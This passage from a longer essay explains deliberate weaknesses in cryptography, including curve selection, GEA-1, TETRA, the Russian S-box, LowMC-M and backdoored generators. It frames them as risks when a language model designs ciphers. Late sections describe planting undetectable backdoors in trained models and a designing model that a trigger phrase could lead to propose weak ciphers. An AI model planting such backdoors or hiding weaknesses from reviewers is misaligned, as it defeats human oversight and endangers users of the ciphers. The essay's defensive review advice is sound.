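Rigid generation is meant to limit how many alternatives a designer could have considered. One way is to take the smallest number that passes the tests, with no hash or seed. But a designer can still argue for different primes, security levels and forms of the equation, and Bernstein and colleagues counted 294,912 resulting ways to define "smallest".

A stricter rule is to demand the fastest curve that meets the security requirements, since others can measure speed. Bernstein chose Curve25519 this way, and it is now one of the most widely used alternatives to P-256. Its prime is 2^255 − 19, because arithmetic is fast modulo a number just below a power of two, and the gap of 19 is smaller than those of the nearby alternatives. Its equation is y² = x³ + 486662x² + x, a form that allows fast calculations. The number 486662 is the smallest that meets all the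 requirements. Two smaller candidates, 358990 and 464586, failed one of them. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that a designer following such a rule could justify fewer than 960 curves.

The formula from the start of this section shows how much each rule helps against a weakness that affects one curve in 2^20:

| Rule | Curves a designer could justify | Chance that at least one is weak |
|---|---|---|
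| Unexplained 160-bit seed | practically unlimited | practically 100% |
| Digits of a well-known number | about 2^20 | 63% |
| Smallest suitable number | 294,912 | 25% |
| Fastest suitable curve | under 960 | under 0.1% |

These figures apply if weak curves are scattered at random. If a weakness affects one curve in 2^10, a designer has around a 60% chance of finding a weak curve even under the fastest-curve rule.

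A strict rule for choosing curves could do harm if weak curves are not scattered at random. In the 2014 mailing-list thread *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom*, Dan Brown, who had applied for the Dual EC patent, argued that pseudorandom curves resist secret attacks better than rigid ones. A curve with unusually small coefficients is special, and a secret attack might exploit that. In a similar case, the NSA proposed a special family of curves because they were fast, and researchers later found that their structure also speeds up the standard attack slightly. SafeCurves replies that there is no basis for guessing whether a particular curve is more or less vulnerable to an unknown attack than a random one. The public has no such basis, but a designer with a private attack could know the answer and recommend whichever rule suits them.

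Valsorda considers rigidity overrated because reasonable people disagree about which choice is best. Such disagreement is why Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that left only one possible curve. But cutting the options from 2^20 to under 960 makes a targeted search much less likely to succeed.

Public randomness can give better protection if the designers fix everything else first. They publish the complete design, including a program that turns a seed into constants, and name a future event such as a national lottery draw. After the draw, anyone can run the program on the winning numbers. The designers get only one set of constants, which they could not predict, so a weakness that affects one in 2^20 possible sets has only a one-in-2^20 chance of appearing.

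This works only if the designers have to accept the first result. Each time they find an excuse to discard a result and wait for another draw, they get another try. Someone who can influence the draw also gains some choice, and ten bits of influence are worth about a thousand tries. Later users need good evidence that the designers published the program before the draw.

### What a machine designer should publish

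Bernstein and colleagues devised their procedures and excuses by hand, but a language model could write thousands of procedures in an afternoon and give a sensible reason for every step. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a model's persuasive explanation and ask for a record that lets them reproduce the choice of constants.

The record should include the program that searched for the constants, the objective for ranking them, the program's seeds, and the rejected options with their scores. An ordinary program should make the final selection, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. Outsiders can then rerun the search and confirm that they get the same constants. Brainpool's experience suggests that the designers should arrange for an outsider to do this check before anyone adopts the constants.

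Reviewers can also use the record to estimate how many versions of the design the designer could have chosen from. They list each decision, count the reasonable alternatives and multiply the counts, as in the table of BADA55 options. If the total is about 2^10, a designer looking for a one-in-2^20 weakness would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The estimate will be too low if reviewers miss alternatives, so they should ask other models to suggest more.

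Even a perfect record of one search cannot show how many others the designer ran and deleted. Designers can also describe a search that never took place, as some researchers suspect happened with the S-box in a Russian cipher. Registering the search program in advance and letting outsiders supply the seed would largely prevent both.

The record also cannot show why the designer chose the objective. An objective such as speed might favour constants that are vulnerable to a secret attack, and rerunning the program would produce the same bias. The model's written reasons don't settle this, because its real reasons may be different. Having outsiders set the objective before the model sees the problem would help, though a model that knows more than they do could still influence them through its advice.

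Rerunning the program faithfully shows only that it selected its constants as described. If a flaw elsewhere in the design makes the primitive weak with every constant the program could have selected, the primitive will be weak even if the designer runs the search honestly.

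## Weak structure hidden inside a cipher

A cipher can be weak because of how its parts fit together, even if each part looks sound and every constant has a known origin. Reviewers have no single suspicious constant to question, but they can look for properties that would almost never arise by chance. Researchers used this approach to show that GEA-1, a cipher used in mobile phones, had a deliberate weakness.

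### A 64-bit key with 40 bits of security

GEA-1 protected mobile internet traffic on 2G networks. A group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed it in 1998 and kept the design secret. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full analysis in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021), after an anonymous source gave them the algorithm.

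GEA-1 scrambles its 64-bit key and some public data into a 64-bit seed, then loads the seed into three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. Each register is a row of bits that shifts one place at each step and flips some of its bits whenever a 1 drops off the end. At each step, GEA-1 combines a few bits from each register into one output bit, which it XORs with a bit of the message.

Each register on its own can start in any state, but a 64-bit seed can put A and C into only 2^40 different joint states. Together they hold 64 bits, so nearly 2^64 should be possible. The cipher feeds the seed into A from the first bit and into C from the 33rd, wrapping round at the end. With these particular registers, 2^24 changes to the seed (counting no change at all) cancel out in both A and C. Each joint state therefore comes from 2^24 different seeds, and 2^64 ÷ 2^24 = 2^40.

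To exploit this, an attacker needs 65 bits of the cipher's output, which they can work out from 65 known bits of a message. The attack has two stages:

1. Compute the output of B for all 2^32 of its states and store the results in a sorted table of 44.5 gigabytes.
2. Go through the 2^40 joint states of A and C. For each one, work out what B must have produced to give the observed output, and look for that in the table.

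A match reveals the seed, and the attacker can run the scrambling backwards to get the key for the whole session. The researchers needed half an hour to build the table and then about 25 minutes to recover each key, using four 64-core processors.

### How unlikely the weakness was

To see whether chance could explain this, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C. They counted how many of the 64 bits each pair lost:

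| Bits lost | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 998,027 |
| 5 | 1,490 |
| 6 | 366 |
| 7 | 86 |
| 8 | 26 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

GEA-1 loses 24 bits. Each extra bit lost makes a pair about four times rarer, and the chance of losing at least d bits is roughly 2^(1 − 2d). For five bits, the formula gives 1,953 pairs in a million, close to the 1,973 in the table. For 24 bits, it gives one pair in 2^47, or about one in 140 trillion.

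Searching through that many pairs would have taken far too much computation in 1998, so the designers must have had a shortcut. In *Constructing and Deconstructing Intentional Weaknesses in Symmetric Ciphers*, Beierle, Beyne and colleagues found one, which is to start with a change to the seed and look for registers in which it cancels out. There are only 65,536 suitable changes, and about one in 1,250 leads to a usable pair. They found 48 that work, and one of them gives exactly the registers in GEA-1. The same approach could have reduced the security to 38 bits, which suggests that the designers were aiming for 40.

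The designers had a reason to weaken the cipher, because ETSI required it to be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". ETSI didn't specify a number of bits, but a French decree of 1998 relaxed the rules on using and importing ciphers that took at most 2^40 trials to break. The unlikely property, the easy way to produce it and the motive together make a very strong case that the weakness was deliberate.

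### An 80-bit key in a 32-bit register

Police forces, railways and other services in over 100 countries use the TETRA radio system. ETSI also kept TETRA's ciphers secret, until Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted algorithms from a radio and published their analysis in *All cops are broadcasting* (2023).

One of these ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key and compresses it into a 32-bit register before encrypting. An attacker can ignore the key and try all 2^32 register states, which are about 280 trillion times fewer than the possible keys. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* (Alich, Askeland and colleagues) reports that an ordinary laptop can do this in seconds.

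This reduction was clearly deliberate. One of the developers told Crypto Museum that TEA1 could not have received export approval without it, and that anyone reading the code could see it. Customers could not read the code, however. Some governments seem to have known more, since Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American cable from 2006 that described the encryption on exported TETRA radios as "less than 40-bits".

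Export rules explain why TEA1 was weak, but not why it had an 80-bit key. Alich and colleagues point out that ETSI could have complied openly by giving the cipher a 32-bit key. In 2022, ETSI again combined a long key with a lower effective strength in TEA7, which takes a 192-bit key and reduces its effective strength to 56 bits.

A designer who has to publish the whole algorithm could not hide a weakness like TEA1's, because a competent reviewer would notice the small register at once. GEA-1's weakness would have been more likely to escape notice, since a reviewer who tested each register separately would have found nothing wrong.

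### Hiding a pattern in the S-boxes

Academic researchers have built weak ciphers on purpose to learn how well someone could hide a backdoor in a published design. In 1997 Vincent Rijmen and Bart Preneel proposed ciphers with S-boxes, or lookup tables, that turn 8 bits into 32. They chose the tables at random and then altered them so that XORing one selection of the 32 output bits gave 0 far more often than it would by chance. A designer who knows the selection can use linear cryptanalysis to recover part of the key.

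There are about 2^32 possible selections. Rijmen and Preneel argued that nobody could find the right one, even knowing how the trapdoor worked, because checking them all would take too much computation. *Partition-Based Trapdoor Ciphers* (Bannier and Filiol, 2017) reports that Wu and colleagues disproved this by finding a way to recover the trapdoor.

A reviewer can find the hidden selection without checking every one. Suppose it gives 0 for 31 of every 32 entries in the table. If the reviewer picks 32 of the 256 entries at random, there is about a one-in-three chance that the selection gives 0 for all of them. In that case, the reviewer can find it by solving 32 simple equations and confirm it on the remaining entries. Even checking every selection takes only about 2^40 table lookups, which a modern graphics card could do in a minute or so. A designer who relies on a measurement being too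 slow for reviewers to run has to assume that it will stay too slow.

Bannier and Filiol think reviewers would still have missed the trapdoor in a real cipher. Wu and colleagues knew what kind of pattern to look for, which ordinary reviewers would not have known.

### Ciphers that keep groups together

Bannier and Filiol hid a different kind of pattern in BEA-1, the backdoored cipher mentioned earlier. They divided all possible message blocks into groups and designed the cipher so that, whatever the key, any two blocks from the same group encrypt to blocks that share a group.

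A toy S-box on the numbers 0 to 7 shows how this can work:

| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 6, 5 |
| 2, 3 | 0, 3 |
| 4, 5 | 7, 4 |
| 6, 7 | 1, 2 |

The outputs look irregular, but each pair of inputs stays together when the cipher XORs a key into it. For example, keys 4 and 5 both turn the pair 0 and 1 into 4 and 5, which the S-box sends to 7 and 4, so an attacker who sees the message 0 or 1 become 7 or 4 knows that the key is 4 or 5. The output pairs also stay together when the next round XORs in its key, because the two numbers in each pair have an XOR of 3. The pattern can therefore persist through any number of rounds if the mixing steps between the S-boxes also preserve it.

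In a full-sized cipher, the attacker can first search for the part of the key that decides which group goes where, and then for the rest. An earlier paper also called *Partition-Based Trapdoor Ciphers* (Bannier, Bodin and Filiol, 2016) describes a small cipher whose key an attacker can recover this way from a single message and its encryption. For a k-bit key, this takes about 2^(k/2) encryptions instead of 2^k.

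BEA-1 has an 80-bit block, a 120-bit key and 11 rounds modelled on those of AES. Its designers used the backdoor to recover the key in about 10 seconds from 300 kB of messages and the matching 300 kB of encrypted text, according to The Register's *We need to talk about mathematical backdoors in encryption algorithms*. The cipher looks strong to an attacker who doesn't know the backdoor. *Mathematical Backdoors in Symmetric Encryption Systems* (Bannier and Filiol, 2017) calculates that a standard differential attack on ten rounds would need at least 2^117 chosen messages, but only 2^80 different blocks exist. BEA-1's output also passed every test in NIST's statistical suite, because its pattern appears only when the blocks are sorted into the right groups.

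Researchers call designs like this trapdoor ciphers, but anyone who works out the groups can use them as easily as the designer can. The Register reported at the end of 2017 that nobody had found the backdoor in the ten months since the cipher's publication. This is fairly weak evidence that the backdoor was hard to find, because few people had much reason to look. Bannier and Filiol also had no proof that it was hard to find, unlike the designers of LowMC-M, a later cipher with a deliberate trapdoor.

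Nobody can prove that a cipher has no backdoor of any kind, and Filiol told The Register that he therefore does not accept that AES is necessarily secure. But mathematicians can sometimes rule out a particular kind of backdoor. Bannier and Filiol cite work by Caranti and colleagues showing that AES meets conditions that prevent its rounds from all preserving the same division of blocks into groups.

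### The S-box that was supposed to be random

Russia adopted the hash function Streebog as a standard in 2012 and the cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Both use the same S-box, a table that rearranges the numbers from 0 to 255. The designers published the table without explaining how they made it. When cryptographers asked at conferences, the designers usually answered that they had picked it at random from some set and had lost the program that generated it.

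Léo Perrin, a cryptographer at the French research institute Inria, and his colleagues found two complicated ways to compute the table from simpler parts. Perrin then found a much simpler method, which he describes in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2020). This method consists of three equations, and a short program based on them reproduces all 256 entries.

The equations reveal a pattern like the one in BEA-1. The 255 non-zero inputs divide into 17 groups of 15 under the multiplication rule that AES applies to bytes, or a close relative of it. Multiplying any number in a group by one of 15 fixed factors gives any other number in that group. The outputs divide into 16 blocks of 16, whose members differ by XOR with one of 16 fixed values. The S-box sends 16 of the input groups to different output blocks, and each group fills all but one of the places in its block.

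Perrin counted about 2^82.6 different tables with this kind of structure, obtained by changing the constants in his equations. There are 256 × 255 × … × 1, or about 2^1684, ways to rearrange 256 values. A random table therefore has a chance of about 2^82.6 ÷ 2^1684 ≈ 2^−1601 of belonging to the family, which Perrin compares to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

The designers replied through the international standards body ISO, where they were trying to get Kuznyechik adopted. In *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018) said that a pseudorandom search had produced the table in 2007. The search was for a table that resisted differential, linear and algebraic attacks well and left no number unchanged. They wrote that "no secret structure was enforced", and that any table can be represented in many ways.

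A search for good tables can't explain the result. If the designers examined N random tables, the chance that any of them belonged to Perrin's family was at most N × 2^−1601. Even for 2^100 tables, far more than anyone could examine, the chance would be at most 2^−1501.

Perrin chose his family after seeing the table, so an answer to their point about representations has to allow for every other pattern he might have accepted. Very few tables have a short description of any kind. *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian, 2019) uses this fact to measure structure by the length of the shortest known program that computes a table. There are fewer than 2^1000 programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so they can produce at most one in 2^684 of all tables, whatever patterns they use. Perrin's equations take perhaps 100 characters, or 800 bits, in standard notation. Even allowing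 for every other formula of that length, the odds against a random table matching one are about 2^800 to one.

The structure was almost certainly deliberate, but that doesn't make it a backdoor. A backdoor like the one in BEA-1 needs an S-box whose input groups and output groups are both based on XOR, and in the Russian S-box only the output groups are. Perrin notes that Streebog's mixing step interacts strangely with both kinds of group, in a way he and his colleagues did not fully understand. As of his last update, in February 2020, he had found no attack that uses the structure. A few months earlier, he had met the alleged designer, who still maintained that the table was random.

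In a message to an internet standards mailing list, Perrin said he could not think of a good reason to use this structure and keep it secret. He advised people not to use either algorithm until the designers explain the whole process. He didn't think users need to settle whether the structure is a backdoor, since an exploitable flaw would harm them whoever put it there. This seems right, because users have alternatives with published explanations and gain nothing from accepting an unexplained risk.

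### What an unlikely property can prove

Reviewers can apply the same method to a machine's proposal. They choose a measurable property, work out how often it occurs in random designs of the same kind, and ask for an explanation if it is very rare. Bonnetain and colleagues call this measure of rarity an anomaly. A property with an anomaly of 20 should occur in about one random S-box in 2^20. On that scale, the lost bits in GEA-1 score about 47 and Perrin's structure about 1,601.

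A high score shows that somebody probably chose the property, but it doesn't show why. The AES S-box also comes from a short formula and would practically never appear in a random draw. Its designers published the formula and said it gives the lowest known exposure to differential and linear attacks, a claim anyone can check. IBM's S-boxes for DES also had a non-random structure that protected the cipher. When a language model generates an explanation for an unusual choice, reviewers should measure the claimed benefit against some alternatives.

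Some oddities have neither an explanation nor a known use. TEA3, a TETRA cipher for emergency services outside Europe, has an S-box that sends two different inputs to the same output. Its 80-bit key register also splits into two 40-bit halves, so it repeats after about 2^40 steps instead of a possible 2^80. Alich and colleagues found that this would allow an attack on about 75% of keys if a public input to the cipher had at least 32 bits, but it has only 29, and they found no practical attack. The designers may have made a mistake, chosen 29 bits because they knew about the problem, or hidden something that nobody has found yet.

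Reviewers can also mislead themselves by measuring too many things. Someone who tests 1,000 unrelated properties of an ordinary S-box should expect about one of them to have an anomaly of 10 or more. The reviewer has the same freedom that let Bernstein and colleagues produce a curve containing BADA55. The simplest correction is to subtract the base-2 logarithm of the number of tests from the anomaly score. For a million tests, this would reduce GEA-1's score by 20 bits, from 47 to 27, which still corresponds to a chance of about one in 134 million. AI reviewers may run millions of tests, so they should report the total along with their findings.

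After this correction, a weakness that affects one design in a million looks like chance. Finding such a weakness by searching also takes little computation, as with the elliptic curves, so a designer doesn't need anything as conspicuous as the pattern in GEA-1.

Comparing a design with random ones also fails if the random ones are just as weak. ETSI made GEA-2 about a year after GEA-1, adding a fourth register and changing how the cipher loads its seed. Beierle and colleagues found no sign of a planted weakness, but they broke it in about 2^45 steps, given 1,600 bytes of known output. Their attack works because the four registers never mix and the function that combines their bits is fairly simple. Most ciphers built to that plan would have the same weakness, so GEA-2 would not stand out among them. According to Ruhr University Bochum (2021), ETSI decided that phones should stop supporting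 GEA-2 after the researchers contacted it.

The hardest weaknesses to catch are those nobody has thought to measure. Measuring more properties helps. *The Reality of Backdoored S-Boxes* (Fahd, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) examined S-boxes that look random to statistical tests and found that the backdoors had damaged other properties, such as the complexity of the formulas for the output bits. But a designer who knows which properties reviewers measure can adjust a design until it passes, and a machine could do this automatically.

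In *By-Design Backdooring of Encryption System*, Filiol proposes that governments keep some of their tests secret so that designers cannot tune a cipher to pass them. But outsiders would then have to trust the verdict, and a government that wanted to read encrypted traffic could approve a cipher it knew to be weak. Independent teams could partly avoid these problems by choosing their own tests privately and publishing them with the results. A cipher would still pass if its designer's attack depended on a property that none of the teams knew about.

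## When a backdoor can be proved hard to find

Better tests would catch more backdoors, but some would escape any test that reviewers could feasibly run. Cryptographers have built several such backdoors and proved, under standard hardness assumptions, that nobody can find them without the secret. The same theory helps reviewers somewhat, because it shows that a perfect trapdoor in a cipher or random number generator is a form of public-key encryption.

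### What a backdoor can hide

*The MALICIOUS Framework* (Peyrin and Wang, 2020) distinguishes several properties a backdoor can have. A backdoor is undetectable if reviewers cannot tell whether the design contains one. It is unrecoverable (the paper's term is "undiscoverable") if reviewers who know how such a backdoor would work still cannot find the secret that opens it. It is untraceable if using it reveals nothing about it, so a victim who records the attack cannot learn the secret from the recording.

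The suspected trapdoor in Dual EC would have all of these properties, including the last, because the attacker only has to observe the generator's normal output. GEA-1 had little protection beyond the secrecy of its design. Beierle and colleagues point out that anyone with the specification and some knowledge of cryptanalysis could in principle have found its weakness.

"Undetectable" is meant narrowly here, so reviewers may still see that a design leaves room for a trapdoor, as Shumow and Ferguson did. They can reject the design for that reason without showing that anyone planted one.

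### Backdoored generators and public-key encryption

In 2015, Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues proved in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* that generators with a trapdoor exist if and only if there is a form of public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look like random bits. They proved this by showing how to turn each into the other.

The designer builds the generator from such an encryption scheme and keeps the secret key. For each request for random bits, the generator uses its current state to choose a fresh key and encrypt it. It outputs the encrypted key and uses the unencrypted key as its next state. The output looks random to outsiders, but the designer can decrypt it to learn the next state. Dual EC works this way with the ElGamal encryption scheme, except that it drops some of the output bits.

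In the other direction, suppose Bob publishes the constants of a backdoored generator and keeps the secret. Alice can then send him a message one bit at a time. For a 0 she sends truly random bits, and for a 1 she sends the generator's output from a fresh seed. Bob can tell the two apart using his secret, but the generator's output looks random to everyone else. If Bob sometimes guesses wrong, a known technique reduces the errors while keeping the message secret.

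A user who suspects a backdoor might hash the generator's output before using it. Dodis and colleagues showed that this fails if the designer knows in advance which hash function the user will apply. The designer can build a generator that encrypts its own state and leaks the result one bit at a time. Before each output, the generator tries candidates until the first bit of the hash matches the next bit to leak, which takes about two tries on average. Hashing works if the user mixes in a random value chosen after the designer has fixed the generator, even if the designer later learns that value. The proof makes strong assumptions about the hash function, but the user doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor. Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues (2016), in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators*, found that designers can build stronger backdoors than Dodis and colleagues had considered.

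### A cipher that only its designer can break

Something similar holds for ciphers. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Leighton (1996), in *Master-Key Cryptosystems*, studied ciphers with a master key that lets its holder read messages without knowing the users' keys. They found that designing a practical one is roughly equivalent to designing public-key encryption much faster than any then available. Rijmen and Preneel, in *A Family of Trapdoor Ciphers*, outlined the construction in 1997. John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who had asked where Dual EC's Q came from, later gave a simple version on a mailing list (Kelsey (2013), in *Opening Discussion*):

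1. Bob designs a cipher with a trapdoor that recovers the key from 10,000 known messages and their encryptions. He publishes the cipher, which serves as his public key, and keeps the trapdoor as his secret key.
2. Alice picks a random key K. She encrypts the numbers 1 to 10,000 under K, then her real message, and sends Bob all the results.
3. Bob uses the trapdoor to recover K and decrypts the message.

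An eavesdropper sees everything Alice sends but would have to break the cipher to read it. With 128-bit blocks, the 10,000 extra encryptions add about 160 kilobytes to each message. That is clumsy, but ordinary ciphers are fast enough that Alice would hardly notice the extra computation.

A designer who hid a perfect trapdoor in a fast, ordinary-looking cipher would therefore have solved what Peyrin and Wang describe as a long-standing open problem, building a public-key scheme from the components of ordinary ciphers. A designer who hasn't solved it would probably have to borrow from existing public-key schemes, which use slower arithmetic on large numbers, curves or lattices. Reviewers can look for this arithmetic in a primitive that has no obvious need for it. Dual EC's slow elliptic-curve arithmetic was one such sign. Dodis and colleagues think their theorem helps explain why nobody has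 reported a backdoored generator in real use that was built only from the components of ordinary ciphers.

The absence of such machinery is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor. The public-key schemes found so far are slow and have recognizable structure, but the theorems don't require a trapdoor to have these properties. A designer who knows much more than the reviewers may know of other schemes that lack them.

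A trapdoor can also be too unreliable or too slow for public-key encryption and still be valuable to a spy. One that worked for only one key in a thousand would be impractical for sending messages, but useful to a government that records millions of connections. One that took 2^60 steps to use would be too slow for Bob, but a thousand of the gaming cards described earlier could do that much work in about 12 hours. Rijmen and Preneel call a trapdoor partial if it fails for some keys or reveals only part of a key. They thought it was fairly easy to give strong evidence that most ciphers of their time had no full trapdoor, but they were more worried about partial ones.

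### LowMC-M and its secret tweaks

Peyrin and Wang's cipher, LowMC-M, is a tweakable block cipher. Besides the key and the message, it takes a public input called a tweak, which changes how it encrypts the message. Disk encryption, for example, can use a different tweak for each part of the disk.

LowMC-M is based on LowMC, a cipher for specialised uses such as computing on encrypted data. To save computation, LowMC applies S-boxes to only part of the block in each round. In one version of LowMC-M, the S-boxes act on 30 of the block's 128 bits. A linear step then mixes the whole block, using a table of 0s and 1s to determine which bits to XOR together. Every round has its own table, supposedly chosen at random.

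As with DES, the attacker follows the difference between two messages. The linear steps change this difference predictably, so only the S-boxes can spoil the attacker's prediction. The designer of LowMC-M makes sure that the difference never reaches them:

1. The designer picks two secret tweaks. The cipher expands each tweak into a long stream of bits with the hash function SHAKE128 and XORs 30 bits of the stream into the S-box part of the block in each round.
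2. The designer computes where the two streams differ.
3. The designer chooses each mixing table so that the difference between the messages matches the difference between the streams when it arrives at the S-boxes. The two differences cancel.

The pattern always holds, so extra rounds would not help if the same designer supplied their tables. The 23-round version contains five such patterns, each with its own pair of tweaks. The longest reveals the 30 key bits used in the last round, and the shorter ones reveal those used in earlier rounds. The designer needs only 12 chosen messages to recover the whole key within seconds.

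The tables reveal little about the backdoor. Each table row that feeds an S-box has 98 bits the designer can adjust, and these must satisfy at most five yes-or-no conditions, which leaves about 2^93 possible choices. Someone who guessed a pattern would still need to find two tweaks that produce it. Peyrin and Wang estimate that this is as hard as trying every key, because it resembles finding a collision in SHAKE128. Their argument that the tables look random is less formal. It also requires the designer not to use the same pair of tweaks for two patterns, because that would leave a mathematical regularity that anyone can compute.

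However, the backdoor is traceable. The designer has to get the victim to encrypt messages under the secret tweaks, and a victim who keeps records can test the recorded tweaks until they find the right pair. The need for secret tweaks also prevents LowMC-M from working as public-key encryption by Kelsey's method. Alice would need the tweaks to encrypt the test messages, but if Bob published the tweaks, everyone could break the cipher. In a conference talk, Beierle and colleagues noted that a backdoor must be undetectable, untraceable and practical to give public-key encryption, and said their own goal was weaker.

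This kind of backdoor needs only a hash function, so looking for public-key machinery would miss it. Beierle and colleagues show that a designer can add one to any tweakable cipher with a rule that outputs the message XORed with the key whenever the hash of the tweak equals a certain published number. A designer who chose a tweak first and published its hash can recover the key from one message, but nobody else can tell whether the designer did this or picked the number at random, which would not let them recover the key. Any reviewer would delete the rule because it has no honest purpose. Beierle and colleagues also built a more natural-looking version from AES, in which the designer adjusts the constants added in each round so that one secret tweak preserves a symmetry in the data through any number of rounds.

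A good defence against both LowMC-M and the AES version is to leave the designer no freedom over the tables or constants. If a fixed public seed determined the tables in LowMC-M, the chance that they would carry a pattern through 22 rounds for a given pair of tweaks would be about one in 2^532 by Peyrin and Wang's formula, so trying many seeds would be hopeless. Rijmen and Preneel advised in 1997 that designers who use random components should explain how they generated them.

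### How LowMC-M held up

Peyrin and Wang knew that their cipher, LowMC-M, might contain patterns that the designer had not planted, but they judged these too hard to find. Tim Beyne and Chaoyun Li then showed that outsiders could find other weak pairs of tweaks and use them to recover keys in most versions of the cipher, even though the planted pair stayed hidden.

Other attacks don't use a backdoor, so a reviewer who cannot find a suspected one may still be able to show that the cipher is weak. Liu, Isobe and Meier (2020), in *Cryptanalysis of Full LowMC and LowMC-M with Algebraic Techniques*, described attacks on LowMC-M that need very little memory but use all the data its designers allow, up to 2^64 messages. *Improved Attacks on LowMC with Algebraic Techniques* reduced the safety margin of some versions of LowMC, the parent cipher, to three or four rounds, using only two chosen messages.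 The sparse S-boxes that make room for the backdoor also help ordinary attackers.

### A weakness that only a stronger analyst can see

The equivalence theorems concern trapdoors that cannot be used without the secret. They do not cover ordinary weaknesses that reviewers have overlooked. Kelsey pointed out that a designer who alone knew about differential cryptanalysis could use the public-key scheme above, but only until other people learned the technique. Until then, the cipher would behave as if it had a trapdoor, even though it contained no public-key components.

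A proof that nobody can find a secret shows that no feasible program could find it, including programs that nobody has written yet. A weakness that a better analyst could find doesn't meet that standard, so the theorems don't limit what a cipher with such a weakness looks like. A version of DES with deliberately weak S-boxes would have been just as fast as the real one and looked just as ordinary.

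A plain weakness is probably a greater danger than a trapdoor when the designer is a more capable machine. A designer that is only slightly ahead has a reason to prefer a trapdoor, because rivals would soon find a plain weakness. If it is far ahead, it can expect rivals to miss the weakness, and it can avoid adding any suspicious structure. Honest errors also produce plain weaknesses, but they would hardly ever produce a working trapdoor whose secret somebody happens to know.

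### Undetectable backdoors in learned models

Machine-learning models raise a similar problem, because customers often pay someone else to train them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a model for approving loans. A dishonest trainer could charge applicants to learn which small changes to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, would make the model approve any loan.

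Their first method adds a signature check to a finished model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Someone who can only query the model cannot find any input on which it misbehaves, though examining its insides might reveal the check.

The second method keeps the backdoor hard to find even for a customer who has the complete model and its training data. It works for certain simple models whose training starts from a large collection of random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed procedure but draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. For one type of model, distinguishing them from numbers drawn as agreed would require solving a hard lattice problem.

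*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only tamper with the labels on training examples cannot get the same protection. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. The proof assumes that the defender has these examples, which may be hard to get.

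The same danger applies to a cipher if it contains random-looking data that the designer could have chosen. A large model has billions of numbers that nobody can explain individually, while the mixing tables in the 23-round LowMC-M come to about 47 kilobytes. AES has far less room for this kind of secret because its 256-byte S-box comes from a short formula. But Dual EC needed only one unexplained point, so a short description is no guarantee. Reviewers should count the designer's free choices, as with a curve's constants, whatever the specification's length.

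Some of the remedies also apply to cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so no single dishonest server controls the result. Using a lottery draw to choose a curve's constants is the same idea. They also suggest adding noise to a model's inputs to disrupt the trainer's small changes, but a cipher's users can't do this because decryption has to recover every bit.

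The model that designs a cipher could itself have a backdoor that makes it propose weak ciphers when its instructions contain a particular phrase. Goldwasser and colleagues' strongest proofs cover only simple models, but Kaneko cites work in which Draguns and colleagues write a hidden check directly into a model's weights. Even a thorough inspection of the designing model would therefore be a poor substitute for analysing the cipher it proposes.

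## What proofs establish and what they leave open

Nobody can prove that a practical cipher has no weakness, though users might ask a machine designer for such a proof because some backdoors are provably infeasible to find. Designers offer more limited proofs instead. A reduction shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a stated mathematical problem, and a bound shows that one type of attack would take too much work. A computer can check either proof line by line, but people still have to decide whether it proves what users need.

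### A reduction from start to finish

Full Domain Hash, a signature scheme by Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, has one of the simplest reductions. The scheme needs a function f that anyone can compute but only the signer can reverse. In RSA, f(x) is the remainder when x^e is divided by n, and the signer reverses it using the secret prime factors of n. To sign a message m, the signer finds the number s for which f(s) equals the hash of m. Anyone can check the signature by computing f(s) and comparing it with the hash of m.

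Suppose someone has a program, the forger, that produces valid signatures on messages the signer never signed. The reduction uses it to build a second program, the solver, that reverses f on a random target y without the secret factors. The proof treats the hash function as a table of random numbers. The forger has to ask for each entry, and the solver makes up the answers:

1. The solver guesses which of the forger's hash requests concerns the message it will eventually forge, and answers that request with y.
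2. For every other message, the solver picks a random x and gives f(x) as the hash. It now knows a valid signature on that message, namely x.
3. If the forger asks for signatures on any of those messages, the solver supplies them.
4. If the guess was right, the forger returns a number s for which f(s) = y, and the solver has reversed f. If not, the solver starts again.

With the toy values n = 33 and e = 3, the solver might pick x = 5. Then 5³ = 125, which leaves 26 when divided by 33, so the solver gives 26 as the hash and keeps 5 as the signature. The forger can't tell that the hash was chosen this way, because x is random and f only shuffles the numbers from 0 to 32, so the hash is random too.

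If reversing RSA is infeasible, forging signatures must be very hard too. Reviewers can stop searching the scheme itself for shortcuts and concentrate on the proof's assumptions that RSA is hard to reverse, that n is large enough, and that the hash function behaves randomly. A dishonest designer can still undermine any of these assumptions. For example, a designer who supplies the sabotaged SHA-1 described earlier can forge signatures even though the reduction contains no mistake.

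Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, consider it fairly harmless to assume that a hash function behaves like a random function. They write that in over two decades this assumption has failed only for contrived schemes that violate obvious design principles. But their confidence applies to well-designed hash functions, so users should choose one that didn't come from the machine.

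### What a loose reduction is worth

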